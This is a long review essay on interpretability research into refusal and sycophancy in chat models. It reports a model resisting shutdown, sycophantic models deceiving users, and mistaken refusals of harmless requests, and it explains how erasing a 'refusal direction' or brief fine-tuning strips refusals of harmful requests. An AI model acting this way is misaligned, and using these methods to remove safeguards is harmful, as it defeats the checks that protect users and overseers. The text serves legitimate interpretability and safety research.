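Casper and the DeepMind team both insist, with good reason, that methods which use a model's internals should be compared with simpler tools, namely prompting, ordinary testing and reading the model's reasoning. When DeepMind investigated why a model sometimes resisted being shut down, the team found the cause just by reading its written reasoning and making a few changes to the prompt. However, Amodei's argument concerns models whose outward behaviour doesn't reveal the problem, so a comparison based on behaviour that anyone can observe doesn't test his claim fairly. A fairer test would use a model that conceals something and compare teams that can look inside it with teams that can't, without telling either what it conceals.

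Finally, they disagree about what researchers learned from working on toy behaviours. Casper thinks the work got researchers used to accepting plausible stories about a few components. Olah thinks close work on small circuits teaches people to distrust such stories. The DeepMind team credits the field with good scientific habits, but admits that other fields have them too and that interpretability may have attracted safety researchers who already liked careful experiments. If so, researchers may have learned less from the toy tasks than they think.

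## The search for a refusal circuit and the single refusal direction

Refusal is the safety behaviour most like a toy task, so it has given researchers the most direct test of whether the name-copying method carries over. Two researchers followed that method almost step by step, starting with a search for attention heads. Six months later they instead published a result about a direction in activation space, which other researchers have been revising since.

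### Six heads that can make a model refuse

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) studied Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta. They wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending 16 with a dangerous object such as a bomb and 16 with a harmless one such as a pie. The fixed wording meant that the requests differed only in the object, just as the prompts in the copying task differed only in one name. They scored each request by subtracting the logit for "Sure" from the logit for "Sorry" at the start of the reply, and this score cleanly separated the dangerous requests from the harmless ones.

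They then copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. As they expected, patching the object's token in the early layers changed the object from a pie to a bomb, and patching the last token in the late layers replaced the finished answer. They also found an unexpected refusal signal in layers 5 to 15, at a bracket in the marker that closes the user's turn. When they patched that token at layer 9, the model declined to explain how to make a pie and warned that doing so without proper training could be dangerous. The response was still about pie, so the patch had changed the model's assessment of the request without changing the topic.

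Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of the model's 1,024 heads stood out. Copying in only those six had a partial effect. The model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When Arditi and Obeso doubled the heads' contribution, it refused outright. It also refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, on the grounds that creating a living being takes careful consideration.

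Arditi and Obeso also tried the opposite experiment, which they described in reply to a reader's question. On harmful requests, they either disabled the six heads or replaced the heads' outputs with those from harmless requests. The model still refused strongly in both cases, so they concluded that the heads were sufficient to cause a refusal but not necessary for one.

Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to patching describes this pattern, which arises when either of two parts is enough by itself. The six heads therefore show one way to make the model refuse, but they don't explain why it refuses a real request for a bomb, since it would have refused without them. This outcome was fairly likely because the search ranked heads by what each could do alone in a harmless run, which doesn't show what else is active in a harmful one. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their name movers and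 then identified the backup heads, whereas Arditi and Obeso inferred that other pathways existed but did not find them. The six heads were also sufficient only when amplified, because a plain refusal required twice their normal output.

Another experiment in the same post turned out to matter more. For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso computed the average difference between its output on harmful and harmless requests. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at the bracket made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress refusals, which disabling the heads had not done. This may be because other components write the same signal, and changing the residual stream affects all their contributions at once. But Arditi and Obeso subtracted the vector at six consecutive layers, which may have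 removed more than the six heads added, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### From components to a direction

By April 2024 Arditi and Obeso were working with a larger group that Neel Nanda supervised. Their post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024) describes the group's search for "the refusal circuit" using activation patching, path patching and attribution patching, a fast approximation that scores many components at once. They found only "the rough outlines of a circuit" and struggled to learn much from it, so they switched from identifying which components matter to looking for the features that the components pass along.

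They now hypothesised that harmful requests on any topic, such as bombs, fraud or harassment, lead to the same internal state, which makes the model refuse. If so, adding that state should make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should stop refusals.

In June the group published the full study. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define the direction as a difference between two averages at a chosen layer and token:

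*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Activations are vectors, so *r* is also a vector. It points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. If a model had only two numbers per activation, a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2) would give *r* = (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. An activation of (3, 7) would have a coordinate of 3 along that direction, and adding *r* would move it to (7, 7).

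The group computed the averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, which gave one candidate direction for each pair of layer and template token after the request. They then used 32 more requests of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

They repeated the procedure in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the chosen direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from the models' activations suppressed their refusals of harmful requests.

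The direction passed both tests in many models, whereas each of the six heads had passed only one. The April post calls the first half of this result unsurprising, because Zou and colleagues had already increased refusals by adding a direction for harmfulness. It also says that the findings strengthen Zou and colleagues' case for studying features rather than circuits. The group had started out with circuit methods but ended up supporting an argument made by critics of those methods.

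Arditi and colleagues describe their study as more an existence proof than a careful account of the best direction. They left open how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, and how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. They also did not claim to know what the direction represents, which might be "harm", "danger", or nothing that people have a word for. Their prompts make this hard to settle because the harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harm. The 2023 template avoided most of that problem but covered only one kind of request.

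### Whether fine-tuning explains the missing circuit

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. In a footnote to the April post, the group suggests that this two-stage training explains why circuit analysis had yielded so little. Studies suggested that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, and that it seems to refine existing circuits, or nudge activations towards regions that produce the desired behaviour, rather than create new circuits. If models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, there may be no special refusal circuit to find.

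In their June paper, Arditi and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing the refusal direction from each of four chat models with the activations of the corresponding base model. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The base models' activations had high similarity to the direction on harmful requests and low similarity on harmless ones, much like those of the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before safety training, which then repurposes it.

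Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, fine-tuned chat models on between 50 and 400 examples until the models began to accept harmful requests. As an internal measure of harmfulness, they used the similarity between the models' activations on these requests and on other harmful requests, and it hardly changed. However, the training was brief and narrow, and refusal may be easier to undo than to instil.

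Both experiments examine the signal but not what happens to it afterwards. A base model has to register that a text is about bombs to predict the next word, so it is not very surprising that it has such a signal. For a chat model to refuse, something must also connect the signal to a refusal, and fine-tuning could have built that connection. A stronger test would be to add the chat model's direction to the base model and see whether it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Kissane and others found that refusal directions from chat models transfer to base models, and that base models already refuse to a substantial degree. If that is right, even the connection partly predates fine-tuning, and the footnote was wrong to assume that models learn refusal only during fine-tuning.

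The claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing mechanisms therefore has fairly good support, but it doesn't explain why the group learned so little from patching. Patching compares two runs of a finished model, so it doesn't matter whether a circuit formed before or during fine-tuning. Researchers also traced circuits around the refusal direction in 2026, which is further evidence that there was something to find.

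A more likely reason is a mismatch between the score and the behaviour. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note that attribution patching measures a component's effect on a single output token, whereas a refusal spans many. When they used it to search all the sparse-autoencoder features of two chat models, it often selected irrelevant ones, because the result depended entirely on which two tokens they compared. It worked much better when they restricted the search to features roughly aligned with the refusal direction. Redundancy probably contributed too, since it was also why disabling heads had failed to stop refusals.

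### Several directions that pass the same tests

More than one direction can be both sufficient and necessary for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's coordinates along two directions sum to more than 5, and a harmful request produces a coordinate of 3 along each. Removing either direction leaves a sum of 3, so the model stops refusing. A harmless request produces 0 along both, and adding 6 along either direction makes the model refuse. Each direction passes both tests, so a researcher who finds one has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

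Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such additional directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it met three conditions: adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, removing it stopped refusals, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. The last condition gave them directions with fewer side effects than the difference of averages.

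They then extended the search to sets of perpendicular vectors *b*₁, ..., *b*ₙ for which every mixture

*v* = λ₁*b*₁ + ... + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. The mixtures form a cone. With two vectors it is the wedge between two arrows at right angles, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a box. Negative weights are excluded because they would push against refusal. The researchers checked each cone by testing 256 random vectors from inside it, and found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tried, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The cones became less reliable as they added dimensions, and this happened sooner in small models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, performance dropped markedly beyond four.

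This contradicts the word "single", but five is very few compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the residual streams of the Qwen models in the study. Researchers can still control refusal from a tiny part of the available space.

Perpendicular directions need not belong to separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the model also expressed the other less in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered activations. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several directions that affected refusal and nearly met this criterion. Each additional direction tended to be weaker than the earlier ones, but the effects accumulated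 when they removed several together in the one model where they tried this. They take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms.

The researchers trained all the vectors to reproduce the same target responses, which they had generated with the original difference of averages. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Because the search selects directions for their control over refusal, it can also find directions that the model never uses on its own. The researchers checked for this by showing that changes to a prompt's text can lower the model's expression of one of the independent directions. Ordinary inputs can therefore influence that direction, but the test doesn't establish that it plays a part in ordinary refusals.

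### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference between the averages also mixes the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse, because a model that behaves as intended refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

They examined activations in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template text that follows it. At the end of the request, the activations for wrongly accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for accepted requests. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the models seem to detect harm by the end of the request and determine whether to refuse a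 few tokens later. Arditi and Obeso's unexpected signal had appeared in the same template text.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at one point and a refusal direction at the other. In the Llama 2 model, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, activations on refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those on accepted requests had −0.14. Adding either direction could still cause refusals. In the Llama 3 model, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals in the other two models.

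Both directions can produce the same behaviour, so the researchers needed a task in which their effects would differ. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If an intervention makes a harmless request seem harmful, the answer should switch to "Certainly", even though "No" sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction produced this switch. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly", as if this direction mainly controlled how willing the reply sounds.

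This kind of contrast, a single word for which two hypotheses make different predictions, made name copying tractable. It also suggests that Arditi and Obeso were wrong to guess in 2023 that their signal stood for harmfulness. A direction taken from the template tokens seems to be closer to the decision to refuse than to the reason for refusing. Olah warned of this sort of mislabelling with his dog-head example.

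If harm and refusal are separate signals, we would expect the harm signal to drive the refusal signal. Yeo and colleagues tested this in two smaller chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders. They identified the features that mattered for refusing harmful requests in each of seven categories. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the category-specific ones. The category-specific features seemed to represent kinds of harm, and damping them also damped the shared refusal features later in the network. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen features, and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.19. This is a short causal chain from harm to refusal. Anthropic has also described a feature for harmful requests in one of its Claude models.

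Another study of the same two models gives a much messier picture. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the smallest sets of features on which refusal depends, across 861 harmful prompts. They pruned their candidates with a simplified version of the search that Wang and colleagues had used to test their circuit's completeness, which left 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. These totals aren't comparable, because the researchers could consider up to 200 candidates per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama before Llama's output degenerated. Some of the features related to harm or violence, but most related to programming and punctuation, according to automatically generated labels that may be inaccurate.

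On the prompts for which they supposedly mattered, 77 of the 110 Llama features and 1,656 of the 2,538 Gemma features were inactive. Yet when the researchers left these inactive features out of the intervention, the model went back to refusing many of the prompts. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the features switch on only when others are missing, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The earlier work on name-copying gave good reason to expect this.

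Both sparse-autoencoder studies chose their candidate features by how closely they aligned with the refusal direction. The studies can therefore add detail about the features around that direction, but they are unlikely to find a refusal mechanism unrelated to it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All the work described so far treats refusal mainly as a response to harmful requests. Models also refuse for other reasons, such as when a question lacks information or asks for something they can't do. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety, policy or professional advice, two concern the limits of what a model is or can do, and two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last is mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

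In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations and counted refusals on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused exactly half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the benign ones. The table gives both refusal rates after steering with five of the directions.

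| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B: should refuse / benign | Llama 3 8B: should refuse / benign | Qwen 7B: should refuse / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Requests for help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
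| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Directions that differ a good deal in geometry thus had nearly the same effect, except the one for incomplete requests, which did little in Llama and nothing useful in Qwen. The manner of refusing did vary. A model steered with the direction for incomplete requests gave terse, confused replies, while one steered with the direction for humanising requests stressed that it was not a person. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as the same control on refusal and differ mainly in how the model refuses.

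At these strengths, however, the models refuse almost everything. Refusals of benign prompts rise as fast as refusals of other prompts, so steering increases refusal in general without making the models better at distinguishing which prompts to refuse. Many of the rates are also close to 100%, which would hide any differences between directions. The researchers also tested weaker settings and report the same trade-off, which makes the finding more convincing than the table alone.

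The similarity scores are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of benign prompts. This shared term raises the cosines even if the kinds of refusal have nothing else in common. In the simple case where all the group averages lie equally far from a common centre, in unrelated directions, the expected cosine is 0.5, which is in the middle of the reported range. The shared term also means that each of these directions includes a push away from the state in which the model answers normally, which may be part of why they all cause refusals.

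Other experiments in the study give better evidence for a common core. Removing the safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place, whereas a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal had a broad effect. Sparse autoencoders revealed a small set of features that recurred across the eleven kinds, along with a long tail of features tied to particular subjects or styles. Steering with the features linked to refusal reproduced the control knob, while random features had a much weaker effect.

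### Why a direction is not a tidier circuit

Experiments show that refusal depends on the single direction, but the direction is only one intermediate quantity. Patching had failed to find a neat circuit, which would explain which components compute refusal and how. For name copying, the equivalent of the direction would be a vector at the last token that represents which name to avoid. A researcher could steer GPT-2 small's answers with such a vector without finding the heads that write and read it. Arditi and colleagues found roughly this for refusal, and the steps that produce and use the direction are still unknown.

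An intervention on a direction doesn't depend on how many heads write the signal or which backups take over. The same recipe worked in 13 models, whereas a list of heads would have described only one. But a direction explains less than a circuit would. When a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, a high coordinate along the direction confirms that the refusal signal is present, but doesn't show which words caused it. The direction alone also couldn't have shown that a model can register harm and still comply. Zhao and colleagues learned that by comparing different prompts at different tokens.

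Some of the tidiness comes from the method. Subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one direction for each layer and token, however many mechanisms produce refusal. The discovery was that this one direction gave so much control. The later studies do not contradict that, but they undermine the further inference that refusal has only one dimension. The April post supported this inference by observing that the main axis of variation in the activations separated harmful from harmless requests, but the largest variation in a mixture of two very different sets of prompts will often be the difference between the sets.

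The tools of circuit analysis carried over to refusal. Researchers used matched prompts to locate the signal, patching in both directions to show the limits of the six heads, and a procedure from the name-copying paper to help uncover dormant backups. The expectation that a small set of heads would explain the behaviour did not hold, at least in the form Arditi and Obeso first tested. Yeo and colleagues found the closest thing to a circuit in these studies, a chain from harm features to refusal features, by starting from the refusal direction and working outwards.

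## Steering and explaining sycophancy

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal but left open what computes it and how later layers use it. In a September 2026 study of both questions in a single model, the answers for refusal and sycophancy differed sharply.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They attribute it partly to fine-tuning on human judgements of which reply is better. In the data they analysed, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

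### Flattery, agreement and backing down

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks, the model might echo the false opinion by answering "5". It might also flatter the user by calling them brilliant, whatever answer it gives. Over a longer exchange, it might back down from a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans or to the Stegosaurus. The model correctly says humans. The user replies only "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer.

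The forms of sycophancy make different demands on a model. To echo an opinion, the model has to pick up an answer that the user has stated. To give in when the user objects without suggesting another answer, it has to abandon its own answer and find a new one. Flattery need not involve an error at all. A general tendency to please could still produce all three.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility for agreement and praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They then computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (where the user is right) and praise, each as a difference between average activations. In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of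 about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to either one stayed below 0.2 throughout. The model thus seems to represent agreement first, and only in later layers to distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one.

Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones. If the direction were a general push towards falsehood, it should also have made the model reject true claims. The steering results therefore count against the idea that the later split simply reflects one kind of reply being false.

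Whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, and reports that their representations are more unified in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Locating the user's opinion

Researchers first applied the name-copying methods directly. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) uses path patching to find the attention heads that most influence sycophantic replies, and checks them with the same kind of knock-out test.

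*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions along with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or a beginner made almost no difference. To see where the opinion took effect, the researchers used the logit lens, which reads off an answer at an earlier layer by applying the model's final output step to the residual stream there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer became the leading one at about layer 19 of 32.

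They also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, which suppressed sycophancy in one direction and induced it in the other. In Llama, however, they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where the answer is nearly finished. The experiment confirms, as expected, that late activations determine the answer, but it doesn't show how the opinion affected those activations.

Genadi and colleagues studied backing down under pushback by training probes on two small models. In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the MLP blocks detected sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy. Steering with the directions from these probes lowered the model's accuracy after pushback from 42.6% to 39.6%, while steering a few attention heads in the middle layers raised it to 53.6%. A direction can therefore detect a behaviour accurately without being useful for controlling it. *Inverted Detection and Control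 in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that adding such a direction can suppress the concept it detects. Genadi and colleagues also tried instructing the models to stay truthful, which raised Gemma's accuracy to 48.1%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction did almost as well as steering, at 48.2% against 49.3%.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of where sycophancy starts. They point out that the heads found in earlier searches might simply retrieve any answer. To distinguish such heads from ones specific to sycophancy, they added a control in which the user states no opinion but two options swap letters, so that the right answer moves from D to B. The model's output changes from D to B, as it does when the model gives in to a user who says "B", but in the control B is correct.

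In Llama 3.1 8B, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered whether or not the user had stated an opinion, which suggests that they retrieve answers. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated one. Disabling a few of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged. In the Mistral and Gemma models, more heads contributed to the sycophancy.

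The opinion heads also worked in other formats. Eight of the top ten recurred when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, and again when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four recurred when the user simply pushed back. Several of the heads specific to pushback encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Echoing an opinion and backing down under pushback therefore seem to differ inside the model too.

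This is a success for circuit methods on a safety behaviour, but the set-up closely resembles name copying. The main experiments use one-letter answers, matched prompts and known facts, and include only questions that the model answers sycophantically. Chen and colleagues do not settle whether the same heads matter in extended dialogue.

For open-ended replies, researchers have relied more on directions. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) describes the method. A model answers the same questions under instructions to be sycophantic and under instructions not to be. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of replies, and adding or subtracting it can make the model more or less sycophantic.

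### How steering reaches the output

Patching normally needs a single logit difference, which a reply many tokens long does not have. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, get round this for refusal by running a model twice on the same prompt and partial reply, once with a steering vector and once without. They measure the logit difference between the two runs' preferred next tokens wherever these differ, and score each edge's contribution to it. They then average each edge's scores over the reply, rank the edges, and use the ranking to build a circuit.

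This also removes the need for matched prompts, since the two runs differ only in the added vector. However, the resulting circuit describes the effect of the vector and contains only edges from the steering layer onwards.

In three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about 10% of those edges recovered 85% of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of computing the steering vector in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and each circuit worked well with the other vectors. A shared circuit could explain why Joad and colleagues' different refusal directions had nearly the same effect.

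When Cheng and colleagues froze where every attention head attends, steering towards or away from refusal lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. Freezing what the heads copied reduced the effect by 64%. This steering therefore mostly changes the content that heads pass on. In the name-copying circuit, by contrast, the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend.

### What produces the direction and what carries it onwards

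Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used this token-by-token comparison and added the missing first half. They split the computation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, at the layer of a chosen direction. The relevant quantity at that layer is the activation's coordinate along the direction.

- The reconstruction circuit consists of earlier edges that recover the coordinate after an intervention has changed it.
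- The transmission circuit consists of later edges that carry the effect of steering to the output.

The researchers found both with a fast approximation to patching and required a faithfulness of at least 85%. For sycophancy they used two directions, one computed at the end of the prompt and the other averaged over the reply, as with persona vectors. The table shows their results for circuits with unbroken paths from input to coordinate, or from coordinate to output.

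| | Refusal | Sycophancy: prompt direction | Sycophancy: response direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Reconstruction circuit | 699 of 260,956 edges (0.27%) | 16,451 of 260,956 edges (6.3%) | 14,656 of 471,191 edges (3.1%), the largest tested |
| Its faithfulness | 98.8% | 101.3% | 77.1% |
| Transmission circuit | 8,000 of 194,117 edges (4.1%) | Not reported | 2,998 of 70,157 edges (4.3%) |
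| Its faithfulness | 87.1% | Not reported | 91.6% |

The transmission circuits carried most of the steering effect in actual replies. Steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 3%, or to 9% when its effect could travel only through the transmission circuit. A random circuit of the same size carried no detectable effect. For sycophancy, steering lowered a language-model judge's average score from 80.2 to 38.7, or to 39.4 through the transmission circuit alone.

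For refusal, the researchers also tested whether the earlier computation mattered because of its effect on the coordinate. They knocked out a separate set of edges, the 3,000 highest-scoring ones, without requiring them to form complete paths. This moved the log-odds of refusing, measured at the end of the prompt and positive when refusal is more likely than not, from 4.943 to −9.734. Restoring only the layer-15 coordinate brought them back to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

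For sycophancy, they asked how much of the effect of an ordinary instruction passes through the response direction. Each question had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal one. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the sycophantic answer, using average log-probability per token. This preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one, a difference of 0.397. They then kept the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of the layer-20 activations with values from the other run:

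- Replacing only the coordinate removed 29.73% of the difference.
- Replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.51%.
- Replacing the complete state removed 80.80%.

Replacing the complete state probably falls short of 100% because the researchers replaced it only at the reply's tokens, so later layers could still attend to the original instruction in the prompt. A single number per token accounts for more than a third of the whole state's effect. That is a large share, but most of the instruction's effect passes through other parts of the activations.

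### Why control is not explanation

The two sycophancy results are compatible because the experiments make different comparisons. A transmission circuit consists of the edges through which an added steering vector reaches the output. The model may rarely use those edges without that vector.

Suppose sycophancy depends on the sum of an activation's coordinates along two directions, A and B, and that an instruction to flatter raises the coordinate along A by 1 and the coordinate along B by 3. Subtracting 4 along A cancels the instruction's effect on sycophancy. The edges from A to the output carry all of the steering effect but only a quarter of the instruction's effect. A search based on steering along A would find those edges and miss the ones from B, however faithful the resulting circuit was.

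Steering vectors often change a model's activations more than anything that occurs naturally, which makes it more likely that they alter its answers without working through its own representation of the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests such vectors in two models on simple word tasks. When the experimenters kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. The vector was therefore not a substitute for the models' own representation of the task.

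Steering vectors can also change behaviours they weren't derived from. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one, but according to the paper, this doesn't prove they work through different mechanisms.

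A developer who only wants to reduce flattery can use any vector that works. But monitoring only the response direction would miss much of what an ordinary instruction changes.

### How far the comparison holds

The experiments tested refusal and sycophancy in different ways, so they don't quite establish that refusal has a small mechanism and sycophancy a large one.

The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.73% for sycophancy measure different things. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu knocked out edges and then restored the coordinate. Because they had chosen those edges for their contribution to the coordinate, it is not very surprising that restoring it repaired most of the damage. For sycophancy, they changed the instruction and measured how much of the resulting difference the coordinate carried. The matching test for refusal would swap the coordinate between a harmful request and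 a harmless one, but they do not report that test.

The 699-edge circuit also depends on an artificial intervention. Its corrupted run is the same harmful request with the refusal direction erased at every layer. The circuit therefore shows which edges rebuild a signal that the researchers removed, but not how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When they used natural pairs of instructions for sycophancy, the circuits were much larger, and one from instruction to output needed 99,979 edges to reach a faithfulness of 76.8%. Refusal might also need many more edges if the comparison were between harmful and harmless requests, but the researchers warn against comparing edge counts across unmatched targets.

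"Natural" sycophancy here also means obeying an instruction to be sycophantic. Such an instruction may change a reply's tone and content as well as its agreement with the user. If sycophantic agreement and praise have separate directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found, one averaged direction would capture neither fully. Chen and colleagues found a sparse set of heads when the only change was a user's opinion about a factual question. The breadth of the sycophancy circuits may therefore come as much from the many differences between prompts as from the trait itself.

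Still, some evidence for a real difference between refusal and sycophancy doesn't depend on circuits. Removing the refusal direction at one layer changed the log-odds from 4.943 to −4.064, so the model favoured complying. For sycophancy, the researchers moved the coordinate by twice the natural gap between the two instructions. Moving it along the response direction closed only 21.0% of the gap in behaviour, along the prompt direction 54.5%, and along both together 74.9%. Refusal seems to depend more heavily on its direction than sycophancy does in this model, but whether the same is true of other models is unknown.

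Wang, Variengien and their co-authors explained what each class of head in the name-copying circuit does. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu identify which edges matter, but they don't describe what the 699 edges compute together. Knowing the direction did help them find a smaller circuit. When they joined a circuit leading to the direction with one leading from it, the combined circuit had 10,699 edges and a faithfulness of 85.6%. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges for a similar result.

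### Reducing sycophancy did not reliably improve refusal

If models sometimes comply with harmful requests out of sycophancy, making them less sycophantic should make them refuse more often. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 models. In each, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same request. They then fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers while adding that feature's direction to the activations, and removed the direction before testing. Because the added direction already pushed the models towards sycophancy, fine-tuning did not have to change the weights as much to produce it.

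Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, this method cut the rate of sycophantic replies by 53.5 percentage points in the largest model but raised refusal of harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusal by 7.1. Adding random features could match the gains in refusal. The weak transfer to refusal is more striking because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of prompt used to find the feature, with complying as the sycophantic answer and declining as the independent one.

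The results changed when each harmful request ended with an appeal to trust, praise or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had lowered the models' refusal rates on such requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. Selected versions trained with the added direction had refusal rates 14.5 to 26.4 points higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned models. Wang, Zou and Wu chose some of these versions after exploratory changes to the training recipe, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Eagerness to please still plausibly affects refusals mainly when a request appeals to it. The models' refusals of plain harmful requests depended on something the sycophancy feature did not control.

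## Detecting deception without a known circuit

In the sycophancy experiments, researchers could usually tell when a model had given in to a user, because they knew the right answer and could check that the model gave it without the user's influence. To call the same reply a lie, they would also need to know what the model believed at that moment, and to call it deception, they would need to know what it was trying to achieve.

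### One reply with several explanations

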